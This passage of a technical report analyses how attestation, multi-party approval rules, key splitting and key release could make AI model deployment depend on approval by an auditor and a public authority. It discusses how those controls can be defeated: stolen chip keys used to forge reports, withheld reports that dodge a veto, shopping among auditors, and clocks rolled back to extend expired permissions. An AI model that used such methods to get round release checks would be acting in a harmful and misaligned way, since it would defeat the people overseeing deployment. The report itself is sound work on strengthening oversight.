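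Governments can also put pressure on cloud operators. The Ritual engineer cites national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The US government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023, and the engineer argues that everyone should expect TEEs to fail against the state in which they run. That seems too strong, because the letters only demand records and the post gives no example of an order to tamper with a server. The risk hardly affects approval by an authority in the same country as the server. It matters more to a foreign authority, or to a developer who fears that the state might copy its weights.

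A developer that uses its own data centre would be vouching for itself. The report would still help catch mistakes, such as a machine that someone forgot to update, and make cheating harder for a single employee without physical access. But it is weak evidence that the company hasn't deliberately decided to cheat. An outside endorsement would help, and Intel's format allows someone other than the owner to sign. The auditor could therefore visit the data centre, record the chip identifiers and sign the endorsements itself. Chuang and colleagues likewise suggest accepting only specific processors that are known to be in secure places. But the developer would still have sole access to the machines once the auditor left, so the auditor would also need seals, cameras or repeated visits. A simpler option is to run the test in an independent cloud and use the developer's data centre only for the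 released service.

A rival state has the skill to extract signing keys, controls the building that houses the hardware and has legal power over everyone who works there. Damage to its reputation may not deter it from forging reports, and employees who might expose the forgery could face prison. A valid report from such a facility therefore deserves little more weight than the state's own word. A report that reveals a violation is more informative, since a state is unlikely to forge evidence against itself. To learn more, an authority would need inspectors on site or hardware that both sides had examined and sealed.

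These differences can be put in numbers. Assume that an approved system always produces a valid report. Let $f$ be the chance that a machine running something else would produce one too, because someone was able and willing to forge it. The odds that the system is the approved one then change as follows:

$$\text{odds after the report} = \frac{\text{odds before the report}}{f}$$

Say the authority initially sees a 20% chance that the machine is running something else, which means odds of 4 to 1 that it isn't. The values of $f$ in this table are guesses, chosen only to show how the calculation works:

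| Source of the report | Assumed $f$ | Remaining chance that the system is not the approved one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cloud, endorsed machine | 1% | 0.2% |
| Supposedly the same cloud, no endorsement | 30% | 7% |
| Developer's data centre, no inspection | 30% | 7% |
| Rival state's facility | 90% | 18% |

The second and third rows are the same because in both cases the developer could have signed the report with a key from its own server. Renting from an independent cloud is useful evidence only with the endorsement. In the last row, the report barely changes the authority's view.

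An approver who doubts any single site can have the same test run at several. The Ritual engineer observes that one honest operator is then enough to reveal a false result, because its output will differ from the others. The difference in scores would have to exceed the normal random variation between runs. But as with tests on several vendors' hardware, each additional site is another place from which the weights or the auditor's questions could leak.

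### Revoking a compromised machine

When a key turns out to have leaked, verifiers have to stop accepting it. How much else they must reject depends on what leaked:

- **The key for one firmware version.** The vendor fixes the flaw and raises the version number, and verifiers raise their minimum. AMD has dealt with several software flaws in this way, and the machines stay in use.
- **All the keys of one chip.** Verifiers have to reject the chip itself, whatever firmware version it reports.
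- **A method that works on a whole generation.** Nobody knows which chips attackers have already used it on. Verifiers can reject the entire generation, or accept only machines whose holder they trust and whose firmware is current.

Vendors publish lists of revoked certificates, but a chip gets on the list only after someone has discovered the theft and told the vendor, and a thief who wants to forge reports will keep quiet. Sakurai notes that the vendor may also take time to act, which is why TEE Anchor lets the organisation withdraw its own endorsement at once. Checking the organisation's list of withdrawn machines added less than a millisecond. The check is optional, though, and a verifier that skips it will keep accepting those machines.

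Intel's endorsements are harder to withdraw. The draft by Bronk and colleagues has no way to revoke a single endorsement and relies on expiry dates. It recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool defaults to five years. If someone stole a key two months into a five-year endorsement, they could keep using the key with that endorsement for another 58 months. Monthly endorsements would reduce that to a few weeks. An issuer can also use a separate intermediate key to sign the endorsements for each batch of machines, then cancel the whole batch by revoking that key's certificate.

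The draft also recommends a factory reset when a machine changes hands. The reset gives the machine a new identifier, which the old endorsement does not match. A reset alone is not enough to recover from a stolen key, although the Ritual engineer presents it as a way to do so. A thief who copied the key would still have the old certificate and endorsement, which match each other and would pass until Intel revoked the certificate or the endorsement ended.

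### Approvals that relied on a compromised key

Discovering a leak also casts doubt on approvals that the attestors have already given, since a single forged report could have misled every attestor who relied on it. Withdrawing all of these approvals would be excessive, because a report that a genuine chip signed before the theft is as reliable as before. But the signature doesn't help distinguish earlier reports from later ones, since the thief can sign a report today and put last year's date on it.

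Independent records solve part of this problem. The verifier has a record of when it sent a nonce and received the answer, and a transparency log can prove to everyone else that a statement existed by a certain day. The parties still need to know the earliest date on which someone could have taken the key.

Suppose the auditor tested the model on a cloud server on 3 March and the service opened on the same server on 1 April. On 10 June, the cloud operator finds in its access records that an unknown technician opened the server on 20 April. If the March test is in the log, its result still stands. The reports from 20 April onwards are in doubt, so the operator should move the service to another machine and produce a new report. The attestors do not have to vote on the model again, but nobody can be sure what users were talking to during those seven weeks.

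If the server had belonged to the developer, there might be no reliable access records, and the period of doubt would start on the day it was delivered. The auditor would have to repeat the test on a different machine. A flaw found in a whole generation of chips raises the same problem on a larger scale. Shen and Qin told AMD about their attack in 2026, but the weaknesses were in Milan processors from the start, and someone else could have found them earlier. An authority that had accepted Milan reports would have to find out who held each machine at the time.

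A leaked signing key does more damage when signed statements depend on one another. In a chain such as PAL\*M's, which runs from a dataset through training to a test score, doubt about one statement weakens every statement that depends on it. Repeating a test may take minutes or hours, but repeating a training run could take months. A developer that wants its training claims to remain credible after a future leak could have machines from two vendors sign them, or keep the records an auditor would need to recheck part of the run.

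Repeating a test restores confidence in the score, but it can't make exposed weights or questions secret again. If someone was reading the server's memory, the developer has to assume that any weights on it at the time were copied, and the auditor has to retire any questions that were on it. Replacing the server's keys protects only what the parties load afterwards.

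## How attestors can count in a multi-party approval

A developer, an auditor and a public authority can all accept the same attestation report and still disagree about whether to release the model. The approval rule then determines the outcome, and it must also specify how much weight the report carries.

### Four uses for a machine's report

A rule can make a valid report a *precondition*, so that no approval counts without one. It can count the report as a *vote*, equal to the auditor's signature. It can give the report a *veto*, so that a bad report stops the release but a good one has no effect. Or it can treat the report as *evidence that attestors must cite*, so that people still decide the outcome but must sign the report's hash together with their decision.

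The differences show when the report fails or goes missing:

| Use | Report passes | Report fails | No report arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Attestors can vote | No release | No release |
| Vote | One vote in favour | One vote fewer; the others can still approve | Same as a failure |
| Veto | No effect | No release | Attestors decide without it |
| Cited evidence | Attestors sign its hash with their decision | Attestors can still approve, but on the record | Attestors cannot produce a valid signature |

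A veto is a poor fit for machine evidence, because anyone who expects a bad report only has to make sure that none arrives.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, gives a detailed design for cited evidence. It covers who may restart an AI agent that has halted because its monitoring found a lasting problem. Software assembles a block of evidence containing hashes of the agent's original settings and activity log, a measure of how far its behaviour has drifted, the cause of the halt, the time and a random identifier. A named person adds a decision, reasons and a scope, then signs the evidence and these additions together.

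In a model release, the evidence would be the machine's report, including the model digest and test score. An auditor who approved a model despite a failed check could not later claim to have seen a clean report. But the signature doesn't prove that the auditor read the report, and Fernandez acknowledges that a person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision. The record then shows whose key signed it.

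### Whether the report should have a vote

It can be reasonable to give the attestation report a vote. A machine applies the same check every time and can't be bribed. It finishes in seconds, so a release need not wait for an approver who is away. The vote also involves the chip maker, which usually has no stake in the release. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a design for analysing people's data privately, relies on this kind of separation by dividing trust between the hardware maker and everyone else who runs the platform. Its privacy claims hold as long as either side is sound.

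But that design is strong because an attacker has to defeat both sides. If the hardware's report is one vote among three, an attacker who has won over the other two attestors can ignore it. It also makes no sense to let two attestors outvote a report that the machine had loaded the wrong model.

An unwarranted approval is the more likely problem. A developer who loads the declared software gets a valid report whether or not the model is safe. If that report counts as one of the two approvals a release needs, only one person has to approve the release. Sokolov points out that hardware attestation shifts trust to the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence. Counting the report as an approval therefore in effect makes the chip maker and the verifier approvers, though neither has examined the model.

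For these reasons, the attestation report works better as a precondition for approval, with the votes left to people who have judged the model. The attestors can also cite the report. However, a broken machine or a bug in the verifier can then delay a good release, so the parties need a second machine and a second verifier ready.

### k-of-n rules, and who can force or block an approval

Under a *k-of-n rule*, a release needs approval from at least $k$ of $n$ named attestors. A party that controls $m$ of them can force an approval if

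$$m \ge k$$

and can block one if

$$m > n - k$$

because fewer than $k$ attestors then remain to approve it.

| Rule | Attestors needed to force approval | Attestors needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

With $n$ attestors, the number needed to force an approval and the number needed to block one always add up to $n + 1$. If the set of attestors is fixed, making approval harder to force therefore makes it easier to block. Adding attestors can make approval harder both to force and to block, but only if different parties control them, and one company can control several.

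A two-of-three rule can approve two versions of a model when only one may be released. The developer could sign for version A with the auditor and for version B with the authority, giving each version two signatures. Distributed computer systems avoid this with a stricter ratio. *QUASI* (Ioffe and Malkhi, 2026) assumes $3f+1$ parties, of whom up to $f$ may be dishonest, and requires $2f+1$ to agree. With one dishonest party, that means three of four. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest and would refuse to sign the second version.

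Some attestors can count more than others. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a scheme for insured jobs done by AI agents. When an AI assistant requests the job, the assistant must sign, and so must either the insurer or the human customer. A similar rule could require the authority's signature and one from either the auditor or the developer. The authority could then block any release on its own. It could also approve one without the auditor, since the developer would always be willing to sign.

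### How often a rule gives the wrong answer

Suppose three attestors each wrongly approve 5% of bad systems, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two-of-three goes wrong when exactly two of them make the mistake or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

So the rule approves about 0.73% of bad systems. Now add a 2% chance that one fault, such as a stolen chip key, misleads all three at once:

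$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.00725 = 0.0271$$

Suppose also that each attestor wrongly refuses 10% of good systems. All these rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the rules compare:

| Rule | Bad systems approved, unrelated mistakes | Bad systems approved, with 2% shared failure | Good systems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attestor | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
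| One mandatory attestor and either of two others | 0.49% | 2.5% | 11% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 27% |

Requiring three of three signatures instead of two of three makes wrong approvals 58 times rarer if the attestors have no shared failures. If they do, the stricter rule removes only about a quarter of wrong approvals, because the shared failure keeps the rate at 2% or higher however many signatures are required. At that point, reducing the shared failure prevents more wrong approvals than adding another signature.

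Requiring the third signature also blocks many more good systems. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are bad, then with shared failures included, three-of-three would approve 2.0 bad systems on average, compared with 2.7 under two-of-three, and would block 244 good ones instead of 25. That is about 300 more good systems blocked for each additional bad one stopped. Requiring all three could still be worthwhile, because a blocked developer can usually answer the objections and resubmit, while nobody can recall published weights.

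The calculation makes the rules in the running example look better than they are, because it treats all three attestors alike. The developer is asking for the release and will nearly always approve it. If it always does, two-of-three requires approval from only the auditor or the authority, which lets through 9.75% of bad systems even without shared failures. Giving a machine's report a vote would have the same effect. Three-of-three would then require approval from both the auditor and the authority, which would let through 0.25% of bad systems and block 19% of good ones.

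### What independence requires

The best available measurements of shared failure come from a system in which AI models do the voting. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested panels of models that judge proposed changes to cloud systems, such as deleting old backups. The models come from different families and play different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. A low-risk change goes to two of them and a high-risk change to seven. It passes if

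$$\sum_{i \text{ approves}} w_i c_i \ge \tau$$

where $w_i$ is a weight for model $i$'s past reliability in that field, $c_i$ is its confidence, adjusted for how often it has been right, and $\tau$ is a threshold that rises with the risk. Certain specialists can also veto a change if they are confident enough that it is unsafe.

He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios and reported results for 370 of them, running each five times:

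| Who decides | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, checking its own work | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| The same, without the diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| The same, without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |

The panel of copies did no better than the single model. But the copies were all of a small, fast model, so some of the gap between it and the mixed panel may be due to the weaker model rather than the lack of variety. Dropping only the diversity requirement, which is a fairer comparison, raised unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 6.9%. Vetoes prevented most of the remaining unsafe approvals and blocked only half a percentage point more of the safe changes, probably because only a confident specialist could cast one.

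He and Yu also resampled the votes to make the models' mistakes more or less alike. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% when the mistakes were uncorrelated to 8.4% when they were fully correlated. The correlation between two attestors with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

In the example with a 2% shared failure, each attestor is wrong 6.9% of the time and any given pair is wrong together 2.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.28. That correlation nearly quadruples the wrong approvals under a two-of-three rule, even though it looks modest.

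The scenarios were synthetic, and He and Yu themselves labelled them as safe or unsafe. The study resembles model release only in how the votes combine. Its method for estimating correlation would also be hard to transfer, because it needs many past cases in which everyone knows the right answer, and few released models offer that. Approvers mostly have to look at what their attestors have in common:

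| What the attestors share | How it could mislead them all | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | One method of extracting keys forges every report | Machines from different chip makers |
| Verifier | One faulty or dishonest verifier passes a bad report | A verifier for each attestor |
| Test code and questions | The same bug or weak test gives everyone the same false score | Separately written tests |
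| Funding | Attestors who depend on the developer's fees have a reason to approve | Fees that someone else sets and pays |
| Jurisdiction | One government can put pressure on all of them | Attestors in different countries |

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) warns that a system running on a single type of secure hardware has a central point of attack, however many organisations take part, and recommends mixing types. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *TeeDAO*, add that attackers have broken different TEEs in different ways. For example, attacks on Intel's SGX exploited how processors run instructions ahead of time, while attacks on AMD's SEV exploited weaknesses in its memory encryption. But their assumption that each type of hardware needs its own attack doesn't always hold, because Intel and AMD both had to respond to the memory-bus attack described earlier.

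Writing test code separately doesn't guarantee independent failures either. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by He and Yu, programs written independently to the same specification still failed together. Two auditors who have read the same papers about dangerous capabilities may leave the same gap in their tests.

Using separate verifiers is the easiest improvement on the list, since an ordinary check takes seconds. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes that someone other than the agency using the system run the verifier. The agency publishes the expected hashes in a transparency log when it adopts its policy, so it cannot quietly change them later. In the running example, the auditor and the authority could each check the report against such a list. A mistake in the list would still mislead both unless each had rebuilt the software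 from source.

### Integrity against confidentiality

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can later rely on the vendor it trusts. But they note that a single broken TEE can leak the weights and the audit data.

To see how quickly the risk grows, suppose each vendor's TEE has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others, and the approvers accept a score only if all the machines agree:

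| Vendors used | All broken, so a false score can pass | At least one broken, so the weights can leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

Adding a second vendor provides most of the benefit. A third lowers the risk of a false score by only another quarter of a percentage point and raises the risk of a leak by about 4.5 points. The risk of a false score falls only if the vendors' reports are required to agree. A party that reads only its preferred vendor's report still faces a 5% chance that the report is false.

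The developer and the auditor may reasonably disagree here, since a leak would harm the developer most. One compromise is to run the test on one vendor's hardware and repeat it on another's only if an attestor disputes the score.

A stored secret doesn't have this problem, because its owner can split it into shares. Xu and colleagues describe how the messaging service Signal divides users' secrets among several types of TEE and several cloud providers, so that breaking a few of them reveals nothing. A decryption key is small enough to split this way, but a model normally has to be whole while it is tested, unless the machines compute jointly on shares of it. Xu and colleagues' prototype can do this with an overhead of under 18%, but that is relative to ordinary joint computation, which is already slow. They tested it on a key-value database and general computations, not model audits. Two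 of their three TEE types, SGX and TDX, come from Intel.

### Tying signatures to one request and one list of attestors

Three genuine signatures don't amount to an approval if the attestors signed for different things. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, addresses this for AI agents that want to do something irreversible, such as putting new software into service:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do, and a central service returns a random identifier for the request with a list of the checks it requires.
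2. The agent goes to each checking service, for example one that runs tests and another that scans for security flaws. Each signs its result with its own key, together with the request's identifier and an expiry time.
3. The central service verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times. It refuses if any check is missing.
4. It applies a fixed policy to the results. In the example, the software needs passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals from reviewers, and no serious security flaws.

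This is an $n$-of-$n$ rule for facts, and the two reviewer approvals add human judgement. A TEE's report on an approved calculation can supply one of the facts. The paper includes a working demonstration but no measurements, and it assumes the checking services are independent. Its examples are software deployment and medical prescriptions. Deploying software is similar to releasing a model, except that most of the checks on software have clear right answers.

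The sample test result in the paper contains the request's identifier but no hash of the software that passed the tests, so a reader has to trust that the testing service tested the right build. For a model release, each attestor should sign the model digest and a hash of the evidence along with the request's identifier. He and Yu do the equivalent by including a hash of the proposed change and a hash of the evidence in every signed vote.

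An expiry time alone does not prevent a developer from reusing an approval for one limited trial to start several. When Fernandez submitted one signed decision 1,000 times within five minutes, a verifier that checked only the decision's age accepted every copy. After Fernandez made the verifier record each decision's identifier, it accepted only the first copy.

The list of attestors needs as much protection as the signatures. Suppose each auditor independently approves 5% of bad systems by mistake, and two approvals are required. A bad system has an 8.6% chance of approval if the developer can ask ten auditors, compared with 0.73% if the panel is fixed at three. He and Yu's design prevents this by calculating from a public register which models should vote. The component that carries out the change repeats the calculation and rejects votes from any other panel.

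Someone also has to control changes to the register. Fernandez allows changes only through a signed decision by people already on the register. Xu and colleagues require a set number of members to approve before a machine can join or leave, because a single administrator who could replace members would effectively control the result.

The verifier has to count attestors, not signatures. Fernandez ran 1,000 simulated decisions in each of seven situations, including one in which the same person signed twice and another in which an attacker held one real key and forged a second signature. The software correctly accepted or rejected all 7,000. This shows that the software works, but one person who had registered two keys under different names would still have passed as two attestors.

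### Separate or combined signatures

The simplest way to record a two-of-three approval is to attach each signature separately. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* for software that adds new abilities to robots. The manufacturer, the customer and a regulator might each have to sign a package before a robot installs it. Of the 2026 designs, this is the one whose parties are most like those in a model release, although the researchers tested only software packages.

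The experiment compared one-of-one, two-of-three and three-of-three signing rules against five attacks, including forged signatures and packages altered after signing, in 15,000 trials. All three rules detected 100% of attempts for four of the attacks and 97.6% of attempts to install an outdated version. The main reason to require several signers is that one may be compromised, but none of the five attacks involved a compromised signer. The experiment therefore shows that additional signatures did not lower detection rates, but only the mathematical argument supports their benefit.

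Three signatures increased the signature file from 457 to 1,200 bytes and made checking 2.46 times slower, but a computer could still check a thousand packages in a fraction of a second. Each site keeps its own list of trusted signers, so a hospital and a warehouse can reach different verdicts on the same package. Two countries could also apply different approval rules to the same signatures. Because the lists are separate, a leaked key stays trusted at each site until someone there removes it.

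There are two main ways to combine signatures. In an *aggregate signature*, attestors sign separately with their own keys, and anyone can then merge their signatures into one short signature. He and Yu use one such method, BLS, and keep the individual votes alongside the merged signature so readers can still see who voted for what. In a *threshold signature*, the attestors hold shares of a single key, and any $k$ of them can jointly produce one ordinary-looking signature that usually doesn't reveal who took part.

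A threshold signature doesn't show which attestors signed. This is a serious disadvantage for an approval, because if a model turns out to be dangerous, people will want to know who approved it. A threshold signature also needs a joint procedure to create and use the key, which is partly why Qin and colleagues rejected a scheme called FROST. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, adds that waiting for supervisors to respond may take longer than any of the cryptography. With three attestors, combining their signatures has little benefit.

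Combining signatures is more useful when there are many signers or the signatures are large. Some quantum-resistant signatures, including hash-based ones, have no simple method for merging them. Ioffe and Malkhi note that 100 of them need 100 times the space and checking effort of one, unless someone produces a complex proof that all of them are valid. In their alternative, each party signs only a small part of an encoded version of the statement, and a large enough group covers all of it. They aim to reduce the size and effort more than tenfold while still showing who took part.

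The method is safe only if the honest parties have already agreed on a single statement. If they sign parts of two different statements, an attacker may be able to assemble valid approvals for both. The method could therefore certify a decision the attestors had already reached, but using it to collect their votes on competing versions of a model would be dangerous.

### Disagreement, absence and emergencies

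Attestors should not settle factual disagreements by vote. If the auditor's verifier accepts the machine's report and the authority's verifier rejects it, one of them has made a mistake that someone can find, and the count should stop until they do. If the attestors agree on the facts but disagree about whether the model is safe enough, they can use the $k$-of-$n$ rule to decide. An outvoted attestor should still record its reasons, which may help investigators if something goes wrong.

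A $k$-of-$n$ rule treats silence as a refusal. If each of three attestors is independently unavailable 5% of the time, three-of-three stalls about 14% of the time and two-of-three about 0.7%. Treating silence as consent after a deadline would avoid delays, but an attacker could then gain an attestor's consent just by keeping that attestor offline. Reducing $k$ to match the number of people who respond has a similar flaw, because one person could end up approving alone. A better solution is to name deputies in advance and keep $k$ fixed. He and Yu's system likewise rejects or escalates a change if it can't assemble a suitable panel, rather than improvising one.

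Attestors can also approve some things in advance. *AuthGuard-R* would let a supervisor pre-approve a class of low-risk actions during one mission, but each high-risk approval would apply only to a particular robot and action and would expire at a set time. The standing permission for security patches could also expire, perhaps after 30 days.

Emergencies may leave no time for a vote, for instance when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the approved software and no standing permission covers the fix. He and Yu accept that people then need a way around the normal procedure, but they want it to have strong proof of identity, a limit on how often anyone can use it, a record of each use and a review afterwards. In the robot system, an operator can skip the signature requirement for a single installation, but altered packages stay blocked in every mode. *Quantifying Trust* lets a job go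 ahead without insurance if an acknowledgement of the override is recorded. For a model, an emergency approval could expire after a few days unless the usual number of attestors confirmed it.

Stopping a service should take fewer signatures than starting one. Under a two-of-three rule, any single attestor could be allowed to suspend the service for 72 hours, and extending the suspension would take two signatures. One attestor could then act on an urgent warning without gaining a permanent veto, as long as the rule also barred it from suspending the service again on the same grounds.

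## How approval can be made a condition of running the model

*Key release* can make approval a condition of running the model. The developer delivers the weights encrypted, and a separate service releases the decryption key only after the machine has passed attestation and enough attestors have approved. Withholding a signature alone would not stop the cloud operator from running the model if its machines could already read the weights.

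### From encrypted weights to a running model

In the running example, key release could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key. It gives the encrypted file to the cloud operator and the key to the key-release service. The operator can store and copy the file but can't read it.
2. The parties agree on a release policy. It lists the model digest, the accepted measurements of the serving software, the minimum firmware versions and the approval rule, with each attestor's public key.
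3. The cloud machine starts the serving software in a confidential virtual machine, which creates a temporary pair of keys and asks the service for a nonce.
4. The machine's chip signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the temporary public key. The GPU's report goes with it.
5. The service checks the reports against the policy. It then counts the attestors' signatures on this model digest and this software, leaving out any approval that has expired or that an attestor has withdrawn.
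6. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, so that only this virtual machine can read it, and sends it.
7. The serving software decrypts the weights, hashes them and starts only if the result matches the approved digest.

The final check is necessary because the service handles the key but not the weights. Without that check, a developer who kept the key could encrypt an untested model with it, and that model would load under the tested model's approval.

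Companies already offer most of this. Corvex (2026) announced early availability of a product in which a model's owner checks the host's hardware and software before releasing the key. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, advertises that a customer's key system can require valid attestation before it releases a secret. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and in both, release depends on the state of the machine. Counting attestors' signatures would be a technically simple addition.

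### Who runs the machine and who holds the key

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the startup Mithril Security gave an early public demonstration. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an "AI custodian" that leases a powerful model to a "borrower", who runs it on its own machines. The custodian wants to prevent the borrower from accessing the weights, get a reliable record of how much computing the borrower uses, and have an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The prototype ran the model inside Intel's SGX.

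The partners said that the prototype was not necessarily deployable, because it ran on CPUs and some hardware attacks still needed a remedy. GPUs with their own TEEs have since removed most of the resulting speed problem. Physical attacks are still unsolved, and they matter a great deal because the borrower keeps the machine in its own building.

NVIDIA's reference architecture divides the work among more parties. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each one controls and what it must not be able to reach:

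| Party | Controls | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Encrypted weights, serving software, approved measurements, release policy | The customer's stored data and infrastructure |
| Customer | Who may use the service, what data may enter it, what it may log | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | The protected runtime and the tools for attestation and key release | Unencrypted weights and the customer's data |
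| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network, storage | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, the verifier's policy, the key store | Administration of the machines, by default |

Approval can be made a condition of running the model mainly because the operator and the key-release authority are separate parties. The operator has the encrypted file and the machines but needs the key from the authority, which doesn't run the machines.

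No auditor or public authority appears in the table, and the model provider writes the release policy. A developer using the architecture as it stands could therefore approve its own model. To use the architecture for the running example, the parties would have to require the attestors' signatures on the policy and any later change to it. NVIDIA's *Deployment Pattern* leaves examples of release policies to a later guide, so the architecture currently helps more with assigning roles than with writing the policy.

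NVIDIA also lists threats that the architecture doesn't cover, including a malicious software image from the model provider, flaws in the serving code, physical attacks and a compromised key-release administrator. A malicious image is a minor worry for a company protecting its own model but a major one for an authority checking the developer. The remedy is for the auditor to review and rebuild the image before anyone adds its measurement to the policy.

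### Splitting the key

An administrator who controls the key-release service could release the key without any approvals. The parties can prevent this by dividing the key among the attestors using Shamir secret sharing.

In a toy version, the key is the number 7, and any two of three attestors should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

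where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The developer receives $f(1) = 10$. The auditor receives $f(2) = 13$, which leaves 2, and the authority receives $f(3) = 16$, which leaves 5. Two points determine a line, so any two attestors can work out its value at $x = 0$, which is the key:

| Who cooperates | Calculation (mod 11) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and auditor | $2 \times 10 - 2 = 18$ | 7 |
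| Auditor and authority | $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 5 = -4$ | 7 |
| Developer and authority | $(3 \times 10 - 5) \div 2$ | 7 |

In the last row, 25 leaves 3, and dividing by 2 means finding the number that gives 3 when doubled. That number is 7, because 14 leaves 3.

One share reveals nothing about the key. Someone who has only the developer's share, 10, can draw a line from it to each of the eleven possible keys, and all eleven are equally likely. A rule that needs $k$ attestors uses a curve that takes $k$ points to determine. Real systems use very large primes instead of 11.

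The confidential virtual machine should combine the attestors' key shares, because an attestor that combined them on its own computer would have the whole key. Each attestor can check the machine's report and encrypt its share with the machine's temporary public key, so that nobody outside the machine sees the combined key. This removes the single key-release service, but every machine needs two shares each time it starts. With a thousand machines, each attestor would have to run a server that releases shares automatically, and someone who broke into two of those servers would have the key.

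The attestors can limit that risk by replacing their shares from time to time. In the toy version, they add $5x$ to the line, which changes the shares to 4, 1 and 9 but leaves the key at 7. A thief who stole the developer's old share and later the auditor's new one would calculate $2 \times 10 - 1 = 19$, which has a remainder of 8 when divided by 11, and so would get the wrong key. Replacement helps only if the attestors delete their old shares, and it comes too late if the thief already has two shares from the same set.

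Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, compares this kind of splitting with the more common practice of having software count the approvers' signatures. If the rule needs two signatures, an attacker who steals two signing keys passes the count. Porechna's design, which is for the custody of digital assets such as cryptocurrency, requires ordinary signatures and also a one-time code that the approvers calculate from secret shares:

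$$\sigma = k_1 x + k_2$$

Here $x$ is a number derived from the request, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are secret numbers that the approvers hold only in shares. Each approver applies the formula to its own shares, and enough of the results together give $\sigma$. Someone who stole the signing keys would still need the shares. The approvers must use fresh secrets for every request, because anyone who saw the codes for two requests made with the same secrets could solve for $k_1$ and $k_2$.

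In one version, a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, holds a master key and uses it only when the signatures and the code are both correct. A module guarding a model key could apply the same test. Each approval would then permit one release, and the signatures would show who gave it. But one device would again hold the whole key, so the parties would have to trust its manufacturer.

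Splitting the key also doesn't help if the developer created it and kept a copy. In Porechna's setup, each member contributes a random number and distributes shares of it. The secret is the sum of these numbers, and no member ever knows it. A model key made this way could be assembled only inside a TEE, which would then have to encrypt the weights.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The parties also need a standard way to record which model, software and hardware they have agreed on. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published one proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the design. A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, such as the accepted measurements of the serving software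 and whether the GPU must attest. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it.

The release follows much the same steps as in the running example. The service must already have a record of which manifest to trust. If it accepted whatever manifest the requesting machine supplied, an attacker could write one with lax conditions and sign it with their own keys.

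OPAQUE's public demonstration creates a manifest, signs it with both keys and makes two requests. In the first, the requesting machine reports the approved software, and the service releases the key. In the second, it reports altered software, and the service refuses because the measurement is not on the accepted list. No real attestation takes place. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service and the requesting machine are parts of one ordinary Python program, the evidence is synthetic and the key is a placeholder. The demonstration shows that the code compares measurements correctly, but it does not test whether the hardware protects anything.

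The accompanying test suite has the same limitation. OPAQUE's software passes all 91 tests, but the tests use invented root certificates and omit the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has also run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs are more relevant to an approver, but so far the only evidence for them is the company's own account.

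WCM comes closer than NVIDIA's architecture to what the running example needs, because the builder cannot set the conditions alone. An auditor or a public authority could act as the custodian. But the format provides for two signers with fixed roles, so a rule such as requiring two of three signatures would need an extension or a separate check. Siddique also notes that approved software that can export the weights can still do so after passing attestation.

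### Withdrawing an approval

Once a machine has the model key, nobody can take it back. An attestor who withdraws an approval can stop the key from being released again, but a machine that already has it could go on serving the model for months. Withdrawal therefore works only if permission to use the key expires and the machine has to request it again.

WCM requires the serving software to renew its permission at set intervals. If renewal fails, the software must stop serving and wipe the key. The key will always decrypt the same file, so enforcement depends on the measured software following these rules. Siddique cautions that a change of status in a Python program does not prove that the key has been erased from memory. The software also needs a reliable clock. If it takes the time from the host computer, the cloud operator could set the clock back and keep using an expired permission.

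The length of the permission involves a trade-off. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 machines and each one renews halfway through its permission:

| Permission lasts | A withdrawn model can keep running for up to | Machines keep working through an outage of | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
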